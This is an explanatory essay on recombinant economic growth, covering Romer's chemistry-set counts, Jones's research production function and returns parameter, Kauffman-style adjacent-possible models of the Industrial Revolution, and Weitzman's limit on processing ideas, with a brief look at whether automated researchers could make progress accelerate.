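# Recombinant growth: how combining ideas expands the possibilities for research, and whether automated researchers could exploit them

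## Ideas as combinations, and what returns to research means

Recombinant growth is economic growth that comes from joining existing ideas into new ones. The economist Martin Weitzman named it in a 1998 paper, but almost any invention can be broken down into earlier ideas. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022) describes Gutenberg's printing press as a combination of movable type, paper, ink, some advances in metallurgy and a wine press. The machines that print circuits onto computer chips are combinations on a larger scale. One of them weighs 180 tons and combines inputs from about 5,000 suppliers.

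Gutenberg adapted the wine press for printing, and growers could still use it to press grapes. Economists call this property of ideas nonrivalry, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for everyone else. Jones (2004) builds a theory of growth on it in an earlier handbook chapter, *Growth and Ideas*. Because ideas are nonrival, inventors can draw on the stock of ideas without shrinking it, and every invention that works adds another idea to combine. The smartphone could be invented only after telephones, radio and semiconductors, and once it existed, people could combine it with other things.

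A growing stock of ideas could make further research easier or harder. It gives researchers more ideas to combine and better tools for combining them. But earlier inventors have presumably taken the obvious combinations, and newcomers have more to learn before reaching the frontier. Both effects can occur at once, and working out the balance between them takes a little mathematics. The balance matters even more if AI systems come to do the research, because research would then produce better AI software, which would do the next round of research.

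### Three versions of an old notion

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described invention as combination in his essay "Mathematical Creation", which appeared in English in 1910. Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* reprints a long stretch of it. Poincaré argued that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but there are infinitely many and almost all are of no interest, so the inventor's skill lies in choosing. He thought "choosing" was a slightly misleading word, because it suggests a buyer looking over samples one after another, and a lifetime would be too short for that. In his view, most sterile combinations never enter the inventor's mind. He added that the best combinations often join elements from fields that lie far apart.

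Poincaré's evidence was his own memory. For fifteen days he tried to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist, testing a great number of combinations without result. Then one evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had established that the functions did exist, and writing out the results took a few hours. He supposed that the unconscious mind forms very many combinations and that a sense of mathematical beauty lets only a few through to consciousness. On this view, the fifteen days of failed attempts mattered because they set the right elements in motion. He insisted on checking everything afterwards, since he had sometimes felt certain and been wrong. He also doubted that any machine could do the sorting, because people feel the rules for it but cannot state them. This is one very unusual man's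 introspection, and he called his explanation hypothetical.

Joseph Schumpeter applied the same idea to whole economies. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (English edition, 1934), he argued that "new combinations" drive development. The Yale economist Songyuan Teng takes the phrase to mean repurposing and recombining existing ingredients. Teng sees this happening today when programmers build applications from shared libraries and when chemists vary known molecules in search of drugs.

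Neither Poincaré nor Schumpeter calculated how many combinations are possible. Paul Romer did, in a paper he gave at a World Bank conference in 1992 and published in 1993. In a passage quoted in New Savanna (2020), a blog by William Benzon, Romer asked readers to picture a child trying to find an explosive mixture with a chemistry set of N jars, each holding a different element. With N jars there are 2^N − 1 different mixtures, before considering proportions, temperatures and pressures. With 100 jars, there are about 10^30. If all five billion people then alive had tried a different mixture every second since the universe began, they would have tried less than 1 percent of them.

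Jones's 2022 paper credits Romer with the claim that a chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. That overstates Romer's example by about fifty orders of magnitude, though the claim would be true of a larger set, as calculated below.

### Counting the combinations

Two formulas do most of the work. With n ideas, each can pair with n − 1 others, and since this counts every pair twice, the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. If a combination may contain any number of ideas, then each idea is either in or out. That is two options for the first idea, two for the second and so on, which gives 2^n subsets. (Romer subtracts one for the empty test tube. Someone who insists that a combination must join at least two ideas should also subtract the n single ones, and for any large n this makes no difference.)

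Ten ideas make 45 pairs and 1,024 subsets. A hundred make 4,950 pairs and about 1.3 × 10^30 subsets. With 266 ideas there are only 35,245 pairs but about 10^80 subsets, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. Adding one more idea to a hundred creates only 100 new pairs but doubles the number of subsets.

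Order can matter too, as it does for the steps in assembling a computer chip. Twenty steps can be arranged in 20! sequences, or about 2.4 × 10^18. Jones calculates in the 2004 chapter that someone who had tried one sequence every second since the universe began would still have more than four fifths of them left to try.

A less careful calculation of this kind appears in Romer's encyclopedia article for Econlib, *Compound Rates of Growth*. He multiplies 94 million choices of four chemical elements by 3,500 sets of proportions to get 330 billion recipes, which would take laboratories testing a thousand a day nearly a million years. The 94 million looks like 100 × 99 × 98 × 97, which counts each group of four elements in all 24 of its orders. Counting each group once gives about 3.9 million choices and reduces the time to under 40,000 years. This hardly weakens his point, since he notes that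 real mixtures can have more than four elements, in finer proportions and under many pressures.

### Possible, considered, tested, usable

These are all counts of *possible ideas*, meaning combinations that someone could form from the existing stock, whether or not anyone examines them. According to one story, when Romer presented such figures in an early seminar, his fellow economist George Akerlof agreed that the number was huge but asked whether most of the combinations were like chicken ice cream.

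Akerlof's joke works because "idea" covers several different things. A combination is possible as soon as its ingredients exist. It becomes a *considered* idea when a person or a program brings it to mind and judges whether it merits any work. It is *tested* once someone has spent time, money or computing power on finding out whether it works. If it does work, and someone develops it far enough for others to build on, it is a *usable idea* and joins the stock. A chemist with Romer's hundred jars has 10^30 possible mixtures. She might think over a few thousand, heat a few hundred and keep three. (The last three figures are invented, but no plausible substitutes would bring them anywhere near the first.)

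Poincaré's account has the same stages. Infinitely many combinations are possible, but only a few reach consciousness and are considered, and some of those then fail verification.

The numbers at these stages need not grow together. Adding a 101st jar doubles the number of possible mixtures but adds no hours to the chemist's week. A large number of possible ideas is therefore weak evidence about the future pace of research. Romer was optimistic because the space is so large that there would be plenty to find even if only a tiny fraction of mixtures were valuable. New Savanna stresses that the same space is mostly empty. Both can be right, because Romer's claim is about how many usable ideas exist and New Savanna's is about how long it takes to reach the next one. Weitzman concluded that possible ideas become so abundant that growth comes to depend on the capacity to process them.

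There is also disagreement about which stage takes the most effort. To defend a model in which researchers evaluate an explosively growing number of recipes, Jones suggests that people can discard bad ideas such as chicken ice cream almost at once and that only the good ones take time. If so, considering ideas takes almost no effort, and most of the effort goes into testing them. But this is a conjecture about how minds sort ideas, and part of the support he offers for it is Poincaré's essay.

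### The research production function

Economists usually put the effect of the stock on research into a single formula, the research production function:

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of usable ideas, and dA/dt is the number of new ones per unit of time. R is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the scale. The two exponents carry the argument. (Jones's 2004 chapter has the formula with λ fixed at 1. His 2022 paper has both exponents, with a slightly different stock, the number of ingredients whose recipes researchers have already evaluated.)

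The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the number of new ideas changes when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a year. If λ is 0.5, they find only about 1.4 times as many. The usual reason for a λ below 1 is that researchers duplicate each other's work, as when two laboratories pursue the same result. Jones calls this "stepping on toes".

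The exponent φ (phi) measures how the stock of past discoveries affects current research. If the stock doubles and φ is 0.5, each researcher finds about 1.4 times as many ideas per year as before, because the old ideas serve as tools and ingredients. This is the *standing on shoulders* effect, and it holds for any φ above 0. If φ is instead −0.5, the same doubling means that each researcher finds only about 0.7 times as many. This is called *fishing out*, because each fish caught from a pond makes the next one harder to catch. At φ = 0 the two effects cancel.

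A negative φ can have quite different causes, and the formula does not separate them. Benzon's explanation is that useful ideas lie in clumps, and people have already cleared the ones near where they started, so what remains is far away. The economist Nicholas Bloom, in an interview excerpted on New Savanna, attributes some of the difficulty to researchers' training, because reaching the frontier in economics now takes three or four years longer than it did when he started. If Bloom is right, a researcher who learned faster would have less difficulty, though learning faster would not change the distribution of ideas that Benzon describes.

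There is a trap in all this. It is tempting to think that if growth slows while the number of researchers stays the same, φ must be negative. Divide both sides of the formula by A to get the growth *rate* of the stock:

(dA/dt)/A = c · R^λ / A^(1−φ)

For any φ below 1, a larger A lowers this rate. Suppose φ = 0.5 and a fixed group of researchers has 100 ideas and finds 10 more in a year, a growth rate of 10 percent. By the time they have 400 ideas, the ideas already found have doubled each researcher's productivity, and the group finds 20 a year, but growth has dropped to 5 percent. So measured declines in research productivity, defined as growth per unit of effort, show that φ is below 1 but not that it is below 0. A constant number of researchers would sustain exponential growth forever only if φ = 1, as in Romer's 1990 growth model.

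### The returns parameter

For the growth rate to hold steady with φ below 1, the top of that fraction has to grow as fast as the bottom. The top, R^λ, grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the bottom grows at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

growth rate of A = [λ/(1 − φ)] × growth rate of R

Jones derives this result in both works. The ratio in brackets is the returns parameter, r. When research effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so A doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research input. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, r is 2, and A doubles twice each time cumulative input doubles. If φ is −1 instead, r is 0.5, and cumulative input has to double twice for A to double once.

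Very different combinations of λ and φ can give the same r, so we can't identify the mechanism from an estimate of r alone. For example, r = 1 when there is no duplication and no help from past ideas (λ = 1, φ = 0), and also when there is heavy duplication and a good deal of help from past ideas (λ = 0.5, φ = 0.5).

A high r does not by itself make anything accelerate. In Jones's models research effort grows because the population grows, at a rate that has nothing to do with A. If r is 2 and the number of researchers rises by 1 percent a year, ideas grow by 2 percent a year, steadily, with no explosion in sight. Acceleration needs a loop in which more ideas lead to more research effort. Automated researchers could close such a loop, if better AI software meant proportionally more research from the same computers. Suppose, then, that R is always k times A, with k a constant:

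1. Put R = kA into the formula: dA/dt = c · k^λ · A^(λ+φ).
2. Divide by A to get the growth rate: c · k^λ · A^(λ+φ−1).
3. This rises as A rises if λ + φ > 1, which for φ below 1 is the same as λ/(1 − φ) > 1, or r > 1.

Below that threshold the loop continues, but each cycle adds proportionally less than the last. With λ = 1 and φ = −1, the exponent in the first line is zero, so a research force that grows in proportion to the stock produces the same number of new ideas every year.

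The condition for accelerating progress depends on the assumption that effort grows in proportion to A. If effort grew only with the square root of A, because some other input to research did not improve along with the software, the exponent in the second line would be λ/2 + φ − 1, and r would have to exceed 2 before progress accelerated. A dispute over whether automated research would feed on itself can therefore be about the size of r or about how strongly R responds to A.

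### What accelerating growth looks like

Exponential growth has a constant growth rate. People often use "accelerating" and "exponential" as synonyms, which causes confusion here. The table shows four quantities that all start at 2.

| Type of growth | Period 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | One way to get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | Constant R, φ = 0 |
| Exponential | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | R in proportion to A, r = 1 |
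| Double-exponential | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | Subsets of a stock that goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| Finite-time | 2 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 12.5 | 50 | no finite value | R in proportion to A, λ = 1, φ = 0.5, r = 2 |

The double-exponential row shows what economists mean by combinatorial growth. It counts the possible ideas, which number 2^N, where N itself grows exponentially. Because the underlying stock only doubles each period, the number of usable ideas can grow exponentially while the number of possible ideas grows double-exponentially. Mistaking the second figure for the first can easily lead to far too much optimism.

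The last row is the only one that becomes infinite within a finite time. Its first doubling takes about 1.5 periods, the next about 1.0, and the one after that about 0.7. Because each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into five periods. A double-exponential quantity, by contrast, has a finite value on every future date. For the first three periods, the finite-time row is below the ordinary exponential one, so a short run of unremarkable data does not rule out finite-time growth. No real stock of ideas becomes infinite, so the missing value in period 5 should not be read as a forecast. A formula that implies an infinite stock has left out something that would run short first.

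## Growth when every combination can be tried

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled invention on plant breeding. An agricultural research station crosses existing varieties in search of better ones, and each success can serve as a parent in later crosses. In his model, testing a cross costs money, and that cost eventually determines the rate of growth. To isolate the growth that comes from the combinations themselves, suppose first that researchers can test every new pair of ideas for free, one period after it becomes possible, and that a fixed share of pairs work.

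### Trying each pair once

If a pair that failed last year will fail again, only new pairs are worth testing. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, give Weitzman's definition of their number:

H(t) = C2(A(t)) − C2(A(t−1))

Here C2(A) = A(A − 1)/2 is the number of pairs in a stock of A ideas, so H(t) is the number of pairs that include at least one newly added idea. In the first period nobody has tested any pairs, so every pair counts as new.

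Matt Clancy's example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1 percent of pairs produce a usable idea. Those 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas after rounding down, bringing the stock to 149. The 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, but researchers have already tested 4,950 of them. The remaining 6,076 yield 60 more ideas. (Clancy rounds up to 61 here, so his next total is 210, while the table has 209.) The right half of the table applies the same rule to a stock of 50.

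| Period | Stock, starting from 100 | New pairs | Successes | Stock, starting from 50 | New pairs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 50 | 1,225 | 12 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 62 | 666 | 6 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 68 | 387 | 3 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 71 | 207 | 2 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 73 | 143 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 | 74 | 73 | 0 |
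| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 | 74 | 0 | 0 |

A stock of 100 ideas grows by 49, 40 and 51 percent in the first three periods, which looks like ordinary exponential growth, and then by 89, 214 and 840 percent in the next three. A stock that starts at 50 ideas stops growing when it reaches 74.

### The threshold

Both runs follow the same rule, but a new idea has more successors in one than in the other. Each new idea can pair with every idea already in the stock, so with A ideas it creates about A new pairs. If p is the success probability, about pA of those pairs work. When pA is above 1, each new idea leads to more than one further idea, and every round is larger than the last. When pA is below 1, the rounds shrink. (Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to work out whether an outbreak will spread.)

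With p at 1 percent, the threshold is about 100 ideas. The run that starts with 50 ideas never reaches it. Its last new idea creates 73 new pairs, which should yield 0.73 of an idea, and that rounds down to zero. Rounding only makes the run end sooner. If fractions of ideas counted, the stock would still level off at about 90.

A stock can start below the threshold and still take off, because nobody has yet tried any of the pairs among the starting ideas. To see how much this backlog helps, add up the new pairs from every period. All the intermediate totals cancel, leaving

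A(t+1) = A(0) + p · A(t)(A(t) − 1)/2

If p is 1 percent and fractions of an idea count, growth without end requires at least 51 starting ideas. A society with a dozen tools would need more than 4 percent of pairs to work for the same result.

Once the stock is well past the threshold, the formula is close to A(t+1) = (p/2) · A(t)². The stock multiplied by p/2 then roughly squares each period. In Clancy's example, this product goes from 9.4 to 88 to about 7,700. Here the usable ideas, as well as the possible ones, grow double-exponentially.

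### Giving failed pairs another chance

A pair that failed once might work later, when someone has better materials or a different purpose in mind. Suppose every pair has a fresh chance p of producing something new in every period, whatever happened to it before. If ideas also become available for combination the moment they appear, the stock follows

dA/dt = (p/2) · A²

This corresponds to φ = 2 in the research production function with constant research effort, well above the φ = 1 that gives steady exponential growth. The solution is A(t) = A(0)/(1 − p·A(0)·t/2), which becomes infinite at t = 2/(p·A(0)). Starting with 100 ideas and p at 1 percent, this happens at the end of period 2. There is no longer a threshold, so starting with 50 ideas also leads to infinity, but in four periods instead of two.

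*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) derives the same equation for growth by pairs and shows that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous. If repeated chances come in steps of one period, 100 ideas become 149, 259, 593, 2,348 and 29,901 over five periods. Every figure is finite, and long-run growth is double-exponential, as it was when each pair had one trial. Repeated chances therefore remove the threshold, but they produce an infinity only if there is no delay. In reality, it always takes some time to test an idea and for other people to learn about it.

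### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the phrase "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, with Kauffman among them, turned this into an equation for the number of distinct goods in an economy. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study several versions of it. Written out in this report's notation, with Cm(A) for the number of ways to choose m ideas from A, it is

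A(t+1) = (1 − μ)·A(t) + α₁·A(t) + α₂·C2(A(t)) + α₃·C3(A(t)) + …

- **(1 − μ)·A(t)** is what survives from the previous period. A share μ drops out of use, as buggies and harness shops did after the car arrived. Setting μ to zero means that nothing ever disappears.
- **α₁·A(t)** counts improvements to a single idea, such as a better axe. Cortês and colleagues leave it out of their main version.
- **α₂·C2(A(t))** counts successful pairs. A glider and an internal combustion engine make an airplane.
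- **The remaining terms** count successful combinations of three, four and more. Their coefficients get smaller, because it is harder to make many things work together.

This version extends the one with repeated chances beyond pairs, so combinations of any size get a new chance in every period. That matters a great deal because each new idea doubles the number of subsets. Cortês and colleagues start with two items and assume that none are lost and every combination succeeds. The number of items then goes from 2 to 3, 7, 127 and about 10^38. If the success probability is 1 percent, the explosion comes after 85 steps, and at 0.01 percent it comes after 7,800. Growth follows a "hockey stick", staying almost flat for nearly all of that time and then rising almost vertically.

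Many applications leave larger combinations out of the sum. Koppl and colleagues stop at groups of four. In their baseline, a given group of four is only a quarter as likely to succeed as a given pair, but 50 goods contain 188 times as many groups of four as pairs, so groups of four supply most of the new goods.

If items can be lost, the stock may die out instead of exploding. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, modelled a process in which combinations succeed and items disappear at random. They proved that without loss, the stock explodes in finite time with probability 1. In one setting with ten starting items, the expected wait is about 242 time units, with a standard deviation of 12. With loss, every run ends in either explosion or extinction. When they simulated the same setting ten times with a 1 percent loss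 rate, seven runs exploded and three died out. Runs that reached about 100 items exploded soon afterwards.

Anything in between is very hard to get. Cortês and colleagues calculate that, with two starting items and a 1 percent success probability, growth and loss balance at a loss rate of 0.5 percent. A loss rate of 0.499 percent only delays the explosion from step 85 to step 504, and at 1 percent there is no explosion.

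### The Industrial Revolution as a combinatorial explosion

Koppl and colleagues use the equation to explain why living standards were nearly flat for so long before they took off. In 1990 dollars, world output per person fluctuated between about $450 and $700 before the Industrial Revolution, and by 2008 it was above $7,600. Koppl and colleagues think this change needs no special cause, though historians and economists have proposed many, including Calvinism, England's institutions after 1688 and the exploitation of workers. In their account, people have tinkered in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and this process was bound to produce a long quiet period and then a takeoff. They consider it largely an accident that the takeoff happened in England around 1800.

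In their account, incomes stayed low in the meantime because population grew whenever output did. Eventually new goods arrived too fast for population to keep up. Rulers who seized inventors' gains would have lowered the success probability, but could only have delayed the takeoff.

The claim of inevitability is much weaker than it looks, because it depends on the choice of rule. Koppl and colleagues count net additions, so the stock can never shrink, and they allow failed combinations to be retried indefinitely. If each pair gets only one trial, a small stock can stall, as happened in the run from 50. Steel and colleagues show that if goods can disappear, the whole stock may die out. Crafts and techniques could plausibly have been lost over 200,000 years.

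The fit to the data is not very strong evidence either. Koppl and colleagues simulate world output from AD 1 to 2015 with nine parameters, and they take population from historical estimates instead of deriving it. World population also follows a hockey-stick curve, so part of the shape of the simulated output comes from the input. They also start the simulation with 50 or 88 distinct goods in AD 1. This fitted number isn't a realistic count of goods, because Steel and colleagues, who include one of the same authors, estimate that people in Mesopotamia already had thousands of kinds of tools 3,000 years earlier.

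Other models produce the same curve. Steel and colleagues concede that a simple process without combinations would also produce it if the rate of invention was low for a long time and then rose over a century or two because of mass production, travel and computing. They argue that those changes were themselves products of earlier combinations. That may well be true, but the curve is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show which is right. Koppl and colleagues also mention a 2001 growth model by Charles Jones that generates a hockey stick in population and income, but object that it needs many parameters.

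The equation also fits a suspiciously wide range of things. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) applies it to molecules since the beginning of the universe, to living species and to human tools, and takes the breadth of the fit as a sign that it captures something fundamental. The fit may instead be broad because the equation is flexible and many quantities grow slowly for a long time, then rise sharply. Bellina and colleagues use different terms for different data. For world population, which grew faster than exponentially, they use only pairs. For US patents, which have grown only exponentially, they use combinations of every size and replace time with the number of technology codes in the patent system. Each choice has a rationale, but because the equation can be adjusted to fit both patterns, fitting either one is weak evidence for it.

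Evidence about where inventions happened could be more informative than the world total. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to extract the dates and places of innovations from Wikipedia articles. It finds that innovation has been far more concentrated than population or output, with one continent or a few countries responsible for over half of it through much of history. Innovations per person also differ widely among advanced economies, which presumably have access to much the same ideas. This suggests that local conditions matter more than the accidental story implies, but doesn't refute that story, since a lucky early lead could also compound. *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (2023) adds geography to the equation and finds that innovation spreads in waves, which can sustain further innovation or end in extinction.

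A good fit to past growth also doesn't give a date for the next explosion. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated from past growth that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, but its growth rate has been falling since about 1970. Bellina and colleagues note that such dates depend heavily on where the data end. An extrapolation made in Charlemagne's time would have put the infinity 300 years ahead, and one made in Napoleon's time, a thousand years later, would still have put it 30 years ahead.

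### Which assumptions matter

All of this assumes that any idea can combine with any other. Cortês and colleagues give a counterexample from biology. Dogs evolve by mutation and by breeding with other dogs, but never by merging their genome with that of a coffee bean they chewed. If only a tenth of all pairs are compatible, little changes, because this only divides the success probability by ten and raises the threshold. The effect is much more serious if each idea has a fixed number of compatible partners, say 200, however large the stock becomes. Each new idea then creates 200 new pairs and, at a 1 percent success rate, two successors. The stock grows exponentially but never explodes, because an idea's list of partners doesn't grow with the stock.

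The results also have to be distinct. The original equation counts some items more than once, because the same ingredients can produce the same thing again in every period. For the case where every combination works, Cortês and colleagues removed these repeats, and the sequence 2, 3, 7, 127, 10^38 became 2, 3, 6, 59, 6 × 10^17, which still grows explosively. Growth could slow more if different combinations produce the same thing. Clancy's 17,591 ideas yield about 1.5 million successes in the next period. If only a million distinct inventions were possible (a figure made up for illustration) and the successes were spread over them at random, they would produce about 780,000 different inventions, and there would soon be almost nothing left to find.

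The most important assumption is that the probability of success stays constant as ideas become more complex. In the adjacent-possible equation, a combination is less likely to work the more ingredients it has, but the complexity of those ingredients makes no difference, so two jet engines are as easy to combine as two stone flakes. Clancy doubts that the success rate stays constant, because ideas built from many layers of earlier ideas may be harder to combine. He adds that the rate could also rise, for instance if artificial intelligence helps people find the combinations that work.

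A falling success probability can cancel the explosion in pairs. If it falls in inverse proportion to the stock of ideas, each new idea leads to the same number of further ideas on average, however large the stock, and growth is exponential at most. In Clancy's example, the probability would have to fall from 1 percent at 100 ideas to about 0.006 percent at 17,591. Nobody has good grounds for ruling that out. Output per person has grown at a steady rate for a century, whereas free testing and a constant success probability would make growth accelerate. A falling success probability could explain the difference, and so could the cost of testing.

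## Weitzman's limit on processing ideas

The agricultural research station in Weitzman's comparison would need only an afternoon to list every possible cross between its plants. Growing them takes land, labour and at least a season, so the station can raise only some of them. In his model, long-run economic growth depends less on how many ideas people can come up with than on their ability "to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

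His historical example is Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb filament. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* says that Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of his lamp before he found one that worked. Anyone could have suggested cotton thread, for example, but testing it required a laboratory. According to the Edison Papers, Edison's assistant Charles Batchelor spent two weeks in October 1879 trying to form spirals out of lampblack and failed. Early on 22 October, the staff turned to cotton thread. They fastened a piece to platinum wires, carbonized it in a closed chamber, put it in a bulb under vacuum and connected it to 18 battery cells. It gave about half a candle of light.

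The story may exaggerate how blind the search was. Invention and Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light* describes two popular images of Edison. One is the man trying thousands of substances, and the other is a research manager who had a vision of a complete lighting system and left the technical details to a skilled staff. If the second is closer to the truth, the laboratory probably rejected many materials without trying them. Weitzman's argument would still hold, because it depends only on the tests being costly.

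### Why the number of combinations drops out

The formula for new ideas uses three quantities. H is the number of possible ideas that have just become available, counted as in the previous section. J is the total amount of resources that go into research in a period, so each possible idea gets J/H. And π is the success probability, which now depends on how much researchers spend on each possible idea:

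new usable ideas = H · π(J/H)

In Tsur and Zemel's restatement, an idea that gets no resources has no chance of success. More spending always improves its chances, but each extra dollar improves them by no more than the one before.

Now keep the budget J fixed and let H grow without bound.

1. Spending per possible idea, J/H, shrinks towards zero.
2. Close to zero, the curve π is almost a straight line through the origin, so π(J/H) is approximately π'(0) · J/H. Here π'(0) is the slope of the curve at zero, or the chance of success that the first dollar buys.
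3. Multiply by H, and the number of new ideas approaches π'(0) · J.

H cancels out because doubling the number of possible ideas halves the money spent on each. When spending per idea is already low, halving it also halves each idea's chance of success, so the number of successes stays the same.

As an illustration, suppose the chance that a possible idea proves usable is π(x) = 0.01x/(c + x), where x is the spending on it and c is the amount that gives it half its maximum chance. The chance stays below 1 percent however much anyone spends. (The function and numbers are not Weitzman's.) If a budget of 1,000c is split evenly, 100 possible ideas produce 0.9 usable ones on average, 1,000 produce 5, 10,000 produce 9.1 and a million produce 9.99. With the budget fixed, the average approaches 10 as the number of possible ideas grows.

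Doubling the budget, by contrast, helps more when there are more possible ideas. With 100 possible ideas, it raises the yield only from 0.91 to 0.95, because every idea already has nearly its maximum chance of success. With a million, it raises the yield from 9.99 to 19.96. The yield is therefore limited mainly by the number of possible ideas when they are scarce and by the budget when they are abundant.

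The conclusion still holds if tests have a minimum cost, so that researchers can't spread their budget evenly over every possible idea. If every test costs at least $1 million and 1 percent of tests succeed, researchers will pay for as many full tests as they can afford and ignore the remaining ideas. A usable idea then costs $100 million on average, whether they ignore a thousand possible ideas or a trillion. The best available ratio of success probability to cost replaces π'(0).

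The conclusion depends on π'(0) being finite. Suppose that, for small amounts of spending, the success probability were 0.01 · √(x/c), which is infinitely steep at zero. The number of new ideas would then be 0.01 · √(J·H/c), so a fixed budget would yield twice as many whenever H quadrupled. The number of combinations would still affect growth however large the stock became. Something like this could happen if researchers could learn a lot about each possible idea at almost no cost.

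### The cost of a usable idea

The limit describes a world in which possible ideas are already abundant. To follow the approach to it, Tsur and Zemel write the model in continuous time and reduce it to

dA/dt = sY/Φ(A)

Y is the economy's output and s is the share that goes to research, so sY is the budget J. Φ(A) is the expected cost of one more usable idea when the stock is A. The derivation is short:

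1. When the stock grows, new pairs appear at the rate H = C2'(A) · dA/dt. C2'(A) is the number of new pairs that each new idea creates, which is almost exactly A.
2. The stock grows at the rate dA/dt = H · π(J/H). Divide by H, and π(J/H) has to equal 1/C2'(A).
3. This fixes spending per pair at the amount that gives a success probability of 1/C2'(A). Multiply that amount by the C2'(A) pairs needed for one success, and the result is Φ(A).

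With the same illustrative π, Φ equals 100c/(1 − 100/C2'(A)). The last column of the table shows the value of φ that would describe research at each point, where φ is the exponent on the stock in the research production function. When the stock is 1 percent larger, a fixed budget yields φ percent more ideas.

| Stock of ideas | Success probability per pair | Spending per pair | Cost of a usable idea, Φ | φ at this point |
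|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.91% | 10.5c | 1,150c | 10.5 |
| 200 | 0.50% | 1.0c | 200c | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.11c | 111c | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01c | 101c | 0.01 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 100c | 0 |

Below about 100 ideas, the same threshold as with free testing, the formula doesn't give a cost, because no amount of spending can make one new idea lead to another. Just above that threshold, ideas are extremely expensive, because researchers have to spend heavily on every pair to get close to the maximum chance of success. As pairs become more plentiful, researchers can spend less on each, and the cost of an idea falls. But it can't fall below 1/π'(0), which is 100c here.

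In Weitzman's model, the productivity of research rises substantially as ideas accumulate only until the limit binds. In the table, a fixed budget yields almost six times as many ideas at 200 ideas as at 110, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only about 10 percent. If research budgets always rise in proportion to the stock of ideas, the growth rate at 200 ideas is already half its maximum. Past discoveries make later ones cheaper, but this benefit fades, and φ ends up at zero.

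Tsur and Zemel's version uses continuous time where Weitzman's uses periods, which makes a difference in the early stages. In continuous time, new ideas immediately create more pairs, so doubling the budget doubles the flow of ideas at any size of stock. In Weitzman's version, the number of available pairs depends on the previous period's discoveries, so a doubled budget runs into diminishing returns while pairs are scarce. This delay is probably more realistic, since people need time to learn of an invention before they can combine it with anything. It doesn't affect the limit, where both versions have the same cost per usable idea.

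### A ceiling on tests

In the free-testing example from the previous section, where 1 percent of pairs worked, the stock had grown to 1,871 ideas by period 5, which made 1.57 million new pairs possible.

Suppose instead that from period 5 onwards researchers can carry out only a million tests per period. They then find 10,000 new ideas each period, so the growth rate falls. In the right half of the table, researchers start with the capacity for far fewer tests, 50 for each existing idea, but that capacity grows with the stock of ideas.

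| Period | Stock, one million tests per period | Growth over next period | Stock, 50 tests per idea | Growth over next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,871 | 534% | 1,871 | 50% |
| 6 | 11,871 | 84% | 2,807 | 50% |
| 7 | 21,871 | 46% | 4,210 | 50% |
| 8 | 31,871 | 31% | 6,315 | 50% |
| 9 | 41,871 | 24% | 9,472 | 50% |
| 10 | 51,871 | 19% | 14,208 | 50% |
| 15 | 101,871 | 10% | 107,891 | 50% |

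At fifty tests per idea, researchers run 93,550 tests in period 5, less than a tenth of the fixed capacity. By period 15, however, the stock that started with fewer tests is larger. Neither group of researchers is close to running out of pairs, because each has more than five billion and has tested about 0.2 percent of them.

In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Matt Clancy supposes that each test costs $1 million. At that price, the entire US output of 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. That is enough for every period up to period 5, which takes less than 10 percent of the economy. Period 6 has 153 million new pairs, and no increase in the research budget could cover them.

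The size of the budget has little effect on when this happens. If the country spent 3 percent of output on research instead of all of it, it could run 630,000 tests, and the limit would bind one period earlier. If the economy were a hundred times larger and did nothing but research, it could run 2.1 billion tests. That would be enough for period 6, but there would be about 1.2 trillion new pairs in period 7, so the limit would bind only one period later. A single large increase in capacity therefore brings a brief return to explosive growth and a larger stock of ideas. After that, growth again depends on how fast capacity rises.

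At Clancy's prices, a usable idea costs $100 million in every period of the explosive phase, so research never becomes more productive per dollar. Growth speeds up because there are more pairs of ideas worth testing, and society pays to test them all. Between period 0 and period 5, the number of tests rises more than 300-fold while the stock of ideas rises 19-fold. Spending can grow faster than the stock of ideas only while research is a small part of the economy, because research can't take up more than 100 percent of output.

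### Where steady growth comes from

Once possible ideas are abundant, the stock of ideas grows by π'(0) · J per period, where J is the research budget. The stock can therefore grow at a steady percentage rate only if the budget grows at the same rate.

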